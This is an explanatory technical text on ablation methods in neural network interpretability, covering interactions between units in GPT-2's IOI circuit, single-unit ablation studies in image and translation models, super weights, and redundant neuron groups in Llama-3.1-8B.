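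For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 alone lowered the logit difference by 1.214, and ablating negative name mover 10.7 alone raised it by 1.249. Ablating both should lower it by about 0.6, even though the separate effects nearly cancel, because the interaction was +0.630 (a positive value means a larger drop than the sum of the separate effects). A plausible reason is that a negative name mover lowers the score of whichever name it attends to. In the intact model this is usually "Mary", so removing the head raises the logit difference. Without S-inhibition, the head probably attends more to "John", so removing it raises the difference less.

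Khemais looked for a rule that predicts the sign of an interaction and found none. He measured the interaction between one attention head and one MLP layer in each of three IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% as large as the sum of the two separate effects. One candidate rule, that the interaction takes the sign of that sum, held in only two of the three cases. The exception refutes the rule, which three cases would have been too few to establish anyway.

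Interactions depend on the measure as well as on the network. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 4 logits and each of two units contributes 2 of them. Ablating either unit reduces the logit difference by 2, and ablating both reduces it by 4, so there is no interaction. If the measure is instead the probability of "Mary" given that the answer is one of the two names, it is 98.2% for the intact model, 88.1% with either unit ablated, and 50% with both ablated. The separate effects are about 10 percentage points each and the joint effect is 48, so 28 points count as interaction. An interaction in probabilities may therefore come only from the conversion of logits to probabilities, so it is worth checking whether it also appears in the logit difference.

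### One unit and the rest of the network

Interactions affect the measurement even when only one unit is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat this as an interaction between the unit and everything that reaches later layers by a route that bypasses it. A transformer always has such a route, because the residual stream carries information past every head and MLP.

Noising and denoising together involve four runs of the model, written $Y_{11}$, $Y_{00}$, $Y_{01}$ and $Y_{10}$. The first subscript shows whether the unit's output comes from the clean prompt (1) or the corrupted one (0), and the second shows the same for the rest of the model. $Y_{11}$ is the ordinary clean run, $Y_{00}$ the ordinary corrupted run, $Y_{01}$ the noising run and $Y_{10}$ the denoising run.

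$$\text{measured effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$$

$$\text{pure effect} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

Adding the last two lines gives the first:

$$\text{measured effect} = \text{pure effect} + \text{interaction}$$

Noising gives the measured effect (the natural indirect effect), which is the result of an ordinary single-unit ablation. Denoising gives the pure effect (the pure indirect effect), which is the effect of restoring the unit's clean output while everything around it stays corrupted. The interaction is how much the unit's effect changes when its surroundings change from corrupted to clean. Its sign follows the convention for restoring units, so redundancy makes it negative and dependence on other units makes it positive.

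The formula comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a paper from the medical literature, writes the mediated interaction with the same four terms. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, use two diseases to explain the difference between a pure effect and an interaction. High radiation exposure damages the gonads, and this is a pure effect because the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues but heals if it stops. This is an interaction because the inflammation does harm only while its cause is present.

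Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the formula to every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as the clean one but three unrelated names. The table gives average results in logits for eight heads of the IOI circuit, with ranks among all 144 heads.

| Head | Class | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by measured effect |
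|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
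| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect in the model. Restoring only its clean output in an otherwise corrupted run raises the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by more than 2.5 logits. In the clean run, ablating it lowers this difference by only 0.294, because other heads also favour the right name or compensate when 9.9 is missing. This interaction makes the measured effect 89% smaller than the pure effect. Head 9.6 has the second-largest pure effect, but ablating it in the intact model slightly improves performance, so single-unit ablation would class this name mover as harmful.

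Ranking units by pure effect, which excludes the interaction, produces the opposite error. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads help to signal that a name has occurred before. Restoring this signal in a corrupted prompt with three different names achieves nothing, because there is no repeated name for the rest of the model to rule out. These heads therefore have pure effects near zero, although the intact model loses 0.5 to 1 logit without some of them.

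Comparing each ranking with the IOI circuit shows the size of both errors. Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 are in the top 26 by measured effect and only 14 are in the top 26 by pure effect. Ranking by pure effect misses eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while ranking by measured effect misses name mover 9.6 and several backups. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the 26 circuit heads. The other three, the negative name movers and backup head 11.2, have strongly negative effects under both measures, so ranking by the absolute value of either measure would include them.

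Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that interactions are useful information and should not be eliminated. The table supports this view, since the interaction accounts for the entire effect of head 3.0. Discarding it would mean concluding that the head plays no part in the task. In the terms of Ikram and VanderWeele's example, a doctor who counted only irreversible damage would miss every condition that does harm only while its cause persists.

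The interaction is less informative about a head's role. In this circuit, the three name movers have negative interactions and the S-inhibition, duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all have positive ones, but Wang and colleagues had already sorted these heads into classes by other means. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread thinly over many units, the interactions would be mixtures and hard to interpret. Even in this circuit, the backup heads have interactions of both signs, and the sign does not predict which of them respond when the name movers are ablated.

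The effects also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect. The confidence intervals are narrow only because there are 1,000 pairs. For head 9.9, the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits around a measured effect of 0.294, so ablating it must help on a substantial fraction of prompts. A study that used only a few prompts could easily get the sign of the effect wrong.

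### Ablating the whole circuit

The joint effect of ablating a set of heads is the sum of the heads' pure effects, each head's interaction with the rest of the network, and the interactions among the heads in the set. Noising and denoising heads one at a time measures the first two terms. Measuring the third requires ablating several heads in the same run.

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68, so ablating the other 118 heads as well made the drop 1.07 smaller.

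Only attention heads move information between tokens, so with every head ablated, nothing about the names in the prompt can reach the last token, and the logit difference falls to about zero. The loss of 3.68 is therefore roughly the intact model's whole lead for the right name. Ablating only the circuit loses 4.75, which is more than that lead, so the wrong name's logit ends up about 1 higher than the right name's. The 118 remaining heads still carry information about the prompt, and without the circuit their combined influence favours the subject, perhaps because its name occurs twice. Ablating them as well removes that influence, so the total loss is smaller.

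The effect of ablating a set therefore doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the set contains, because such a measure could never fall when units are added. So although 4.75 is 129% of 3.68, these figures don't show that the circuit accounts for 129% of the behaviour.

The separate effects of the 26 heads add up to about 5.66, not far above the joint effect of 4.75, because large interactions of opposite sign mostly cancel. The 36 negative interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads that feed them add up to −3.5, and the eight positive ones with the negative name movers add up to +2.6. The joint effect would also be close to the sum of the separate effects if the heads hardly interacted, and only ablating smaller groups can distinguish the two cases.

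### How large an interaction can be

The interaction between a unit and the rest of the network has an upper limit that depends on how strongly the later computation bends. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the unit's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that goes around it. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where the unit writes to it, into the final measure. The four runs then correspond to four points in the stream: the corrupted state $z'$, that state plus $\delta_M$, that state plus $\delta_B$, and that state plus both. They are the corners of a parallelogram $P$, and

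$$\text{interaction} = \Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B) - \Psi(z'+\delta_M) - \Psi(z'+\delta_B) + \Psi(z')$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

The interaction is at most the product of the size of the unit's change, the size of the change in everything else, and the greatest curvature of the later computation $\Psi$ anywhere in the parallelogram. Curvature means how quickly the slope of $\Psi$ changes as the stream moves. The proof starts from the fact that the measured effect and the pure effect both come from moving the stream by $\delta_M$, but from different starting points. They can differ only if the slope in that direction differs between the starting points, which requires $\Psi$ to curve along the way.

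A one-dimensional example shows how the limit behaves. Let $\Psi(z)=z^2$, whose second derivative is 2 everywhere, and let $z'=0$, $\delta_M=1$ and $\delta_B=2$. The interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which equals the product of the two changes and the second derivative, 1 × 2 × 2. Halving both changes halves the distance between the prompts but cuts the interaction to a quarter, 2.25 − 0.25 − 1 + 0 = 1.

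The interaction is guaranteed to be zero in two cases. The first is when either the unit or everything around it has the same value on both prompts, so one of the two changes is zero. The second is when the later computation adds the effects of the two changes. This includes any computation that is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the parallelogram. The interaction can also be zero because positive and negative curvature happen to cancel.

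The limit explains why noising and denoising rank heads almost identically when the two prompts are very similar, since both changes are then small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found rank correlations from 0.10 to 0.996 across all their comparisons. They also tested the role of distance directly by gradually moving the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean values towards the corrupted ones, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

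Choosing similar prompts therefore suppresses interactions, but it can also hide components that contribute to the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that if the corrupted IOI prompts had only swapped the names, the analysis would have missed the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which contribute almost entirely through interactions. Small interactions may mean that a network is simple, or that the prompts were too alike to engage much of the mechanism.

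The limit is much less useful for predicting the size of an interaction. Khemais derived a formula, using only the trained weights, for the greatest curvature of one MLP layer and its normalisation step. In five small transformers, the formula's value was between 650 and 2,400 times the largest curvature he found by sampling. He treats the formula as proof that the interaction shrinks with the square of the perturbation once the leading term is removed, not as an estimate of the interaction's size. Researchers still have to do the four runs to measure that.

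### Benchmarks with few interactions

Methods for finding circuits are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using Tracr, which compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance.

These compiled networks are a poor test of whether a method copes with interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions were negligible in 99 of the 129 compiled programs they examined. This is because much of what such networks compute is piecewise affine, meaning it consists of flat pieces joined at sharp bends. If all four runs fall on the same flat piece, the interaction is exactly zero. It can be non-zero only when the runs fall on different sides of a bend, as in the OR and AND networks, which are also piecewise affine.

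On 77% of these programs, a method that scores units one at a time avoids almost all the difficulty it would face on the IOI task, where interactions reverse the ranking of the most important heads. A high score shows that the method can find a circuit whose parts contribute separately. To test whether it can find redundant units, researchers need either the 30 programs with appreciable interactions or trained networks in which someone has already ablated heads in groups.

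## What ablating units one at a time has found

In most trained networks that researchers have examined, ablating a single unit barely changes overall performance. Perhaps individual units do little, other units compensate for the missing one, or overall performance is too broad a measure to detect the effect. Experiments on image classifiers showed that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure, and experiments on attention heads showed how much units can compensate for one another.

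### Units in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network depends most on the units that look most meaningful. They tested a small network that reads handwritten digits and two convolutional networks that classify photographs, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on the larger ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they counted as one unit a whole feature map, the output of one pattern detector applied across the image.

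They scored each unit by its *class selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

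Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This was mostly due to the early layers. They concluded that trying to understand a network by studying its most selective units may be misleading.

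That experiment measured damage as an average over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports similar ablations, with accuracy on each class as well as overall. One of the networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

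In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, ablating a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Looking for the worst of 365 classes is bound to turn up some large drops by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, which gives new directions that each mix many units, and ablated those directions one at a time. The worst-hit class suffered less than when they ablated real units. The search over classes was the same in both cases, so the concentration is a property of the units and not just of the search.

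The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of the overall damage from ablating it, but found that it is a good predictor of the damage to the worst-hit class. A unit can be crucial to a few classes and still hardly affect the average over hundreds of classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* similarly found that some units were important to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

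Even a class with a specialised unit usually depends on several other units. For each scene class, Zhou and colleagues built a set of units by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Ablating five of these units together lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

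### Attention heads removed singly and together

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads one at a time and then in groups. They mainly tested an English-to-French translation model, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation. The model has 96 heads within the encoder, 96 within the decoder, and 96 that let the decoder attend to the source. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

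Michel and colleagues set each of a translation model's 96 encoder heads to zero in turn. Only 8 of these ablations produced a statistically significant change, and four of those improved the translations. The most damaging ablation lowered BLEU by 0.53. At their 1% significance level, about one of the 96 tests would be significant by chance.

They then removed heads from the whole model, 10% at a time. To choose the order, they estimated how strongly the model's loss $L$ responds to a small change in each head's switch $\xi_h$:

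$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value stops helpful and harmful effects on different sentences from cancelling out. Starting with the lowest scores, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads without noticeably hurting performance. They could remove about 40% of the 144 heads in BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points, performance dropped sharply. Ordering the heads by their single-unit ablation effects gave worse results than ordering them by this score. Another order might have allowed more removals, so the percentages are not upper limits.

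The single-head effects that Michel and colleagues published for the 96 encoder heads do not predict the joint effect. Removing 80% of the encoder heads lowered the score to around 30, a loss of about 6 BLEU. But the single-head effects of all 96 heads sum to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, which would mean that the model translates better with no encoder attention than with all of it. Even if we count only the heads whose removal did harm, their separate losses add up to about 2.6 BLEU, less than half of the joint loss. Most of the damage therefore came from interactions between heads, which were positive overall, as redundancy would make them.

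Here the null inference fails in a trained network, and Michel and colleagues call most heads redundant only "given the rest of the model".

Redundancy varied between parts of the translation model. Michel and colleagues also tried keeping only the best head in a single layer. For most layers this lowered the BLEU score little or not at all, but in the last layer that connects the decoder to the source, it lowered the score by 13.56 points.

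In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. In a version trained on film subtitles, they pruned 44 heads for a loss of 0.25 BLEU. The heads pruned last tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject.

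Voita and colleagues combined ablation with further training. They attached a trainable gate to each head, added a penalty for every open gate, and continued to train the encoder while the gates closed. Some surviving heads took over functions of the pruned ones. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows how many heads a network can lose when it is able to adapt, whereas Michel and colleagues removed heads from a finished network without retraining it. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention, they removed 69 of 144 heads, or 48%, with no loss. Retraining probably explains part of the difference from the 20% in the other translation model, but the two models also differed in language pair and size.

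*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests why networks have spare heads, using a simplified mathematical model in which the data contain a known number of hidden features and the network has more heads than features. About one head per feature was needed, and the rest could be removed without significant loss. Real language tasks have no such list of features, so the number of heads needed is not known in advance.

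### One or two neurons with a large effect

Some behaviours depend heavily on one or two neurons. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a factual statement is true. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact, and kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. For each pair, they measured the logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one, summed over the two statements.

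They looked for neurons whose fixed output pattern raises or lowers words meaning "true" or "false", then tested which of them supported the right verdict on both kinds of statement. One neuron stood out in Llama and two in each of the other models. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of these core neurons with their values on the opposite statement:

| Model | Core neurons | Intact margin | Margin after the swap | Share lost |
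|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

The effect is strikingly concentrated, given that these networks have hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only the Llama figure comes from changing a single unit. In the other three models, the researchers swapped two neurons together.

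The swap also does more than remove information, because it inserts evidence for the wrong answer. A value halfway between the two activations would favour neither verdict. If the margin falls evenly along the way, that replacement would cost about half as much, or 26% to 28%. Even after the full swap, all four models still favoured the right verdict on average, so other parts of the network also carry the judgement. (Some other neurons oppose the core's signal, which complicates any estimate of its contribution.)

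A much smaller network provides a clearer example of a single unit with a specific function. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to repeat words given as sequences of speech sounds. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, with 128 units in its encoder and 128 in its decoder. It learned to repeat 30,000 English words without error and correctly repeated 97.25% of a test set of invented words.

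Dager and colleagues then zeroed units one at a time. Most ablations left the error rate below 20%, but ablating unit 49 raised it to as much as 80% for both real and invented words. In these errors, the network usually produced the first sounds correctly but stopped too soon, so that "fishing" became "fish" and "framework" lost its final "k". Longer words were affected most because they were more likely to extend past the point where the network stopped.

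Dager and colleagues also trained ten more networks from different random starting points. In each, only two to four units had an effect above 20%, and ablating the most damaging one caused the same early stopping. This makes it unlikely that unit 49 was an accident of one training run. However, they only replaced activations with zero, so the unit may have been supplying a constant that the decoder needed rather than a signal about each word.

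The same experiment did not find the separate routes for familiar and new words that psychologists have proposed in people. Every ablation hurt invented words at least roughly as much as real ones. This pattern alone does not show that invented words have a separate route, because they may simply be harder and therefore more sensitive to any damage. Stronger evidence would be a *double dissociation*, in which one ablation mainly harms invented words and another mainly harms real words, but no single-unit ablation mainly harmed real words.

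### Damage to everything

Ablating a part can also have a large effect because the whole model depends on it. In an extreme example, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a *super weight* in Llama-7B, which they describe in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. It is smaller than a unit, just one of the output weights that a single early-layer neuron uses to write to the residual stream. Setting it to zero makes the model produce gibberish.

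The table compares this with removing the 7,000 largest other weights. The first five rows give accuracy in per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Test | Intact | Super weight removed | 7,000 other weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 |
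| PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 |
| Winogrande (what a word refers to, two options) | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 |
| Average of seven tests | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211.11 | 6.08 |

On LAMBADA, removing one weight destroys the model's ability to supply the last word of a passage, while removing thousands of others hardly affects it. The positive inference, that the behaviour depends on that weight, is correct. But the result does not show that the weight is where the model finds last words, because removing it also makes performance on the other tests collapse. A researcher who looked only at LAMBADA would miss this.

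Researchers can expose this mistake by testing the same ablation on behaviours that the proposed mechanism should not affect, including the prediction of ordinary text. If those collapse too, the ablation has shown only that the behaviour needs a working model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that whole circuits can also fail this check. Comparison with randomly chosen units is a good safeguard against reading too much into small effects, but it does not expose this mistake. The super weight, for example, passes a similar comparison by an enormous margin.

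Ablating the weight lowers the LAMBADA score by 73 points and the Winogrande score by only 14, but this difference isn't good evidence that the weight specialises in supplying words. Guessing between two options already scores 50% on Winogrande, so the model started only 20 points above chance and lost about 70% of that margin.

Yu and colleagues also traced why removing a single weight does so much harm. The super weight produces an extremely large activation, which the residual stream carries through every later layer at the same place whatever the prompt. Without the weight, the model shifts probability towards very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the ablated model's top prediction is "the" at 9.0%. Restoring the large activation without the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so losing the activation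 explains only part of the harm.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) replicated the finding in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A control that relied on multiple-choice questions would therefore have understated the general damage to that model.

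Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen for their size from five other models and found no measurable effect, which they take as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal. However, Yu and colleagues had already shown that size is a poor way to find super weights, so the search may have missed some in those five models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a possible parallel in models that send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. It reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal to the whole model.

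### What the concentrated cases have in common

The units whose ablation has large and specific effects all seem to encode something simple that the behaviour depends on, such as whether the picture contains a bed, whether a statement is true, or whether a word is finished. The researchers also measured the behaviour narrowly enough to detect the loss. BLEU and overall accuracy average over many such distinctions, so ablating a unit that is vital to one of them has little effect on the score.

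How much a behaviour depends on single units is also affected by training. Zhou and colleagues retrained their scene classifier with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, applied to half of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer. Ablating any one unit in that layer then did much less damage to accuracy on the class it affected most, but the network's overall accuracy fell by 2%. The task and basic design were unchanged, so whether one unit carries a behaviour cannot depend only on the behaviour itself.

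When Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of randomly chosen units, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. They attribute this to memorising taking up more of a network's capacity, which makes a randomly chosen unit more likely to matter. If so, most single-unit ablations in a well-trained network should have little effect.

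The link between simple behaviours and concentrated effects is still a hypothesis. The best support comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ablated every unit in a layer and counted how many had a large effect on some class. The true/false result covers one task in four models, and the early-stopping result covers one small type of network. In both studies the researchers singled out the units with the largest effects, and neither shows how often other behaviours are as concentrated.

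Ablating a single unit can have little effect even when the behaviour is narrow and easy to measure. In the IOI task, GPT-2 small chooses between two names, which is about as narrow as choosing between "true" and "false", and logit difference measures the choice directly. Yet ablating name mover head 9.9 alone lowers that difference only slightly, even though this head has the largest pure effect in the model.

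## Redundant units and distributed codes

Ablating any one unit may barely change a behaviour for either of two reasons. The units may be *redundant*, meaning that several of them can each produce the behaviour alone, so the others suffice when one is removed. Or the behaviour may depend on a *distributed code*, a quantity that many units carry together and none carries alone, so losing one unit removes only a small part of it.

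### Copied or spread out

Suppose two networks each represent how strongly a sentence calls for a plural verb, and the value on the current prompt is 100. The first spreads this value over 100 units that each hold 1, and a later layer adds them up. The second stores the full value in each of five units, and a later layer takes the largest.

| Units ablated | Spread over 100 units, read by summing | Copied to 5 units, read by taking the maximum |
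|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 99 | 100 |
| All but one | 1 | 100 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Ablating one unit removes 1% of the quantity from the first network, which spreads it across the units, and none from the second, which copies it in every unit. Ordinary variation between prompts would easily hide this difference. Ablating all the units destroys the quantity in both networks. The networks differ clearly only when the researcher keeps one unit and ablates the others, which leaves 1% of the quantity in the first network and all of it in the second.

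Ablating more units at a time also distinguishes the two networks. The first loses another 1% with each additional unit, while the second loses nothing until the last copy is ablated. The effect of ablating the spread quantity therefore involves no interactions between units, while the effect of ablating the copied quantity is entirely an interaction among all five.

The result depends on both what the units hold and how later layers use them. If the second network averaged its five copies, ablating one would lower the result to 80 and keeping only one would leave 20, even though each copy holds the full value. Heads and neurons in a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so copies act like a maximum only when the later computation levels off, as in the OR network. Finding the quantity in a single unit's activation therefore does not show that the network could work with that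 unit alone.

Keeping only one unit also fails to preserve the output when the units depend on each other, as in the AND network, but in that case ablating either head alone destroys the output. Researchers can therefore distinguish these arrangements most easily by testing both the removal of each unit on its own and the effect of keeping only that unit.

### Groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

A researcher must know which neurons form a group before ablating all but one of them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers. Without choosing behaviours in advance, they looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered on the same prompts, then worked out what each group did.

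They started with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million from more specialised sources. For each prompt $x$, they scored every neuron $j$ at the last token by

$$a_j(x) = \left| h_j(x)\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial h_j(x)} \right|$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat y$ is the model's top prediction. The derivative measures how quickly the log probability of that prediction changes with the activation. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero, without having to run the ablation.

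The score is thus a substitute for single-unit ablation that takes less computation, and redundancy can make it misleadingly small. Shilov and colleagues partly avoided this by keeping the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, however low their scores. They left out the last two layers, where importance seemed less concentrated in a few neurons, so they had a list of 150 neurons for each prompt.

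Shilov and colleagues then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared on the same list. Two neurons that are both on many lists will often appear together by chance, so they kept only pairs that did so at least five times and far more often than the neurons' separate frequencies predicted. They built a graph with neurons as points and the remaining pairs as links, then used the Leiden algorithm to divide it into densely linked groups, which they call *communities*. They ran the algorithm at six levels of granularity, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared on more than 20% of the lists.

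They tested the groups by ablation on another ten million prompts, because co-occurrence does not show that a group has any effect. In a chosen set of layers containing members of the group, they set MLP neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Test | MLP neurons ablated in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
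| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that the word's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 would mean that it fell to about 82%. The layer-necessity test is needed because, if a prompt hardly depended on the MLP neurons in those layers, ablating nearly all of them would do no harm and any group would appear sufficient.

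A group had to pass all three tests on the same prompt and layers. Even then, the claim of sufficiency covers only the MLP neurons in those layers, because the attention heads and all other layers kept running.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the groups makes the model more likely to predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", at 75%. With the group ablated, the top prediction is "crucial", at 33%. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

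Shilov and colleagues studied the group's six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. They drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group worked on them, so the test is fairer than one using only prompts where the group was already known to work. Before any ablation, the model's top prediction had an average probability of 57%.

| MLP neurons ablated in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top prediction's probability |
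|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 42 points |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 38 points |
| All except the six and the four | 0.053 | 8 points |

Ablating six neurons chosen at random left most predictions almost unchanged. Ablating the group also made little difference when a prompt ending in "an" was part of a common expression, such as "to give you an example", presumably because the model can complete the expression from the phrase alone.

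The last row is the most impressive, because on most of these prompts the model gave nearly the same predictions after losing all but ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers. This also answers the worry that setting activations to zero disrupts the model in itself. If it did, zeroing 86,006 neurons should have badly damaged the predictions.

Ablating just the six neurons did more damage than ablating them together with nearly everything else in their layers. As with the IOI circuit, some of the remaining units probably favour other answers once the specialised ones are gone.

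### Removing the six neurons in every combination

To find out how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which these neurons passed the tests. They ablated the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, and then tried all 64 ways of keeping or ablating the six. Each of the six is in a different layer, so the layer number identifies it.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Average KL divergence |
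|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Ablating any one of the six made almost no difference, but ablating all of them raised the divergence to 4.56.

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own. Keeping only that neuron prevents about 86% of the damage caused by ablating all six. Yet ablating it alone hardly changes the predictions. It isn't essential even in a very small group, since the neurons in layers 5 and 12 do well together without it.

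Shilov and colleagues call the arrangement "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. When only a single unit is kept, the group is much closer to the copied quantity than to the spread one. But votes that simply add up could produce similar results.

Suppose that without the six neurons, vowel-initial words as a group trail all other words by 3 logits, and that each neuron adds 3 logits to them. Their total probability is then about 5% with no neurons, 50% with one and 95% with two, and it approaches 100% as more are added. The divergence from the intact model would be about 3.0, 0.7 and 0.05 respectively, much like the pattern in the table. Every neuron contributes the same amount, and no component compensates for the loss of another. The redundancy arises only because two neurons are enough to raise the probability to about 95%.

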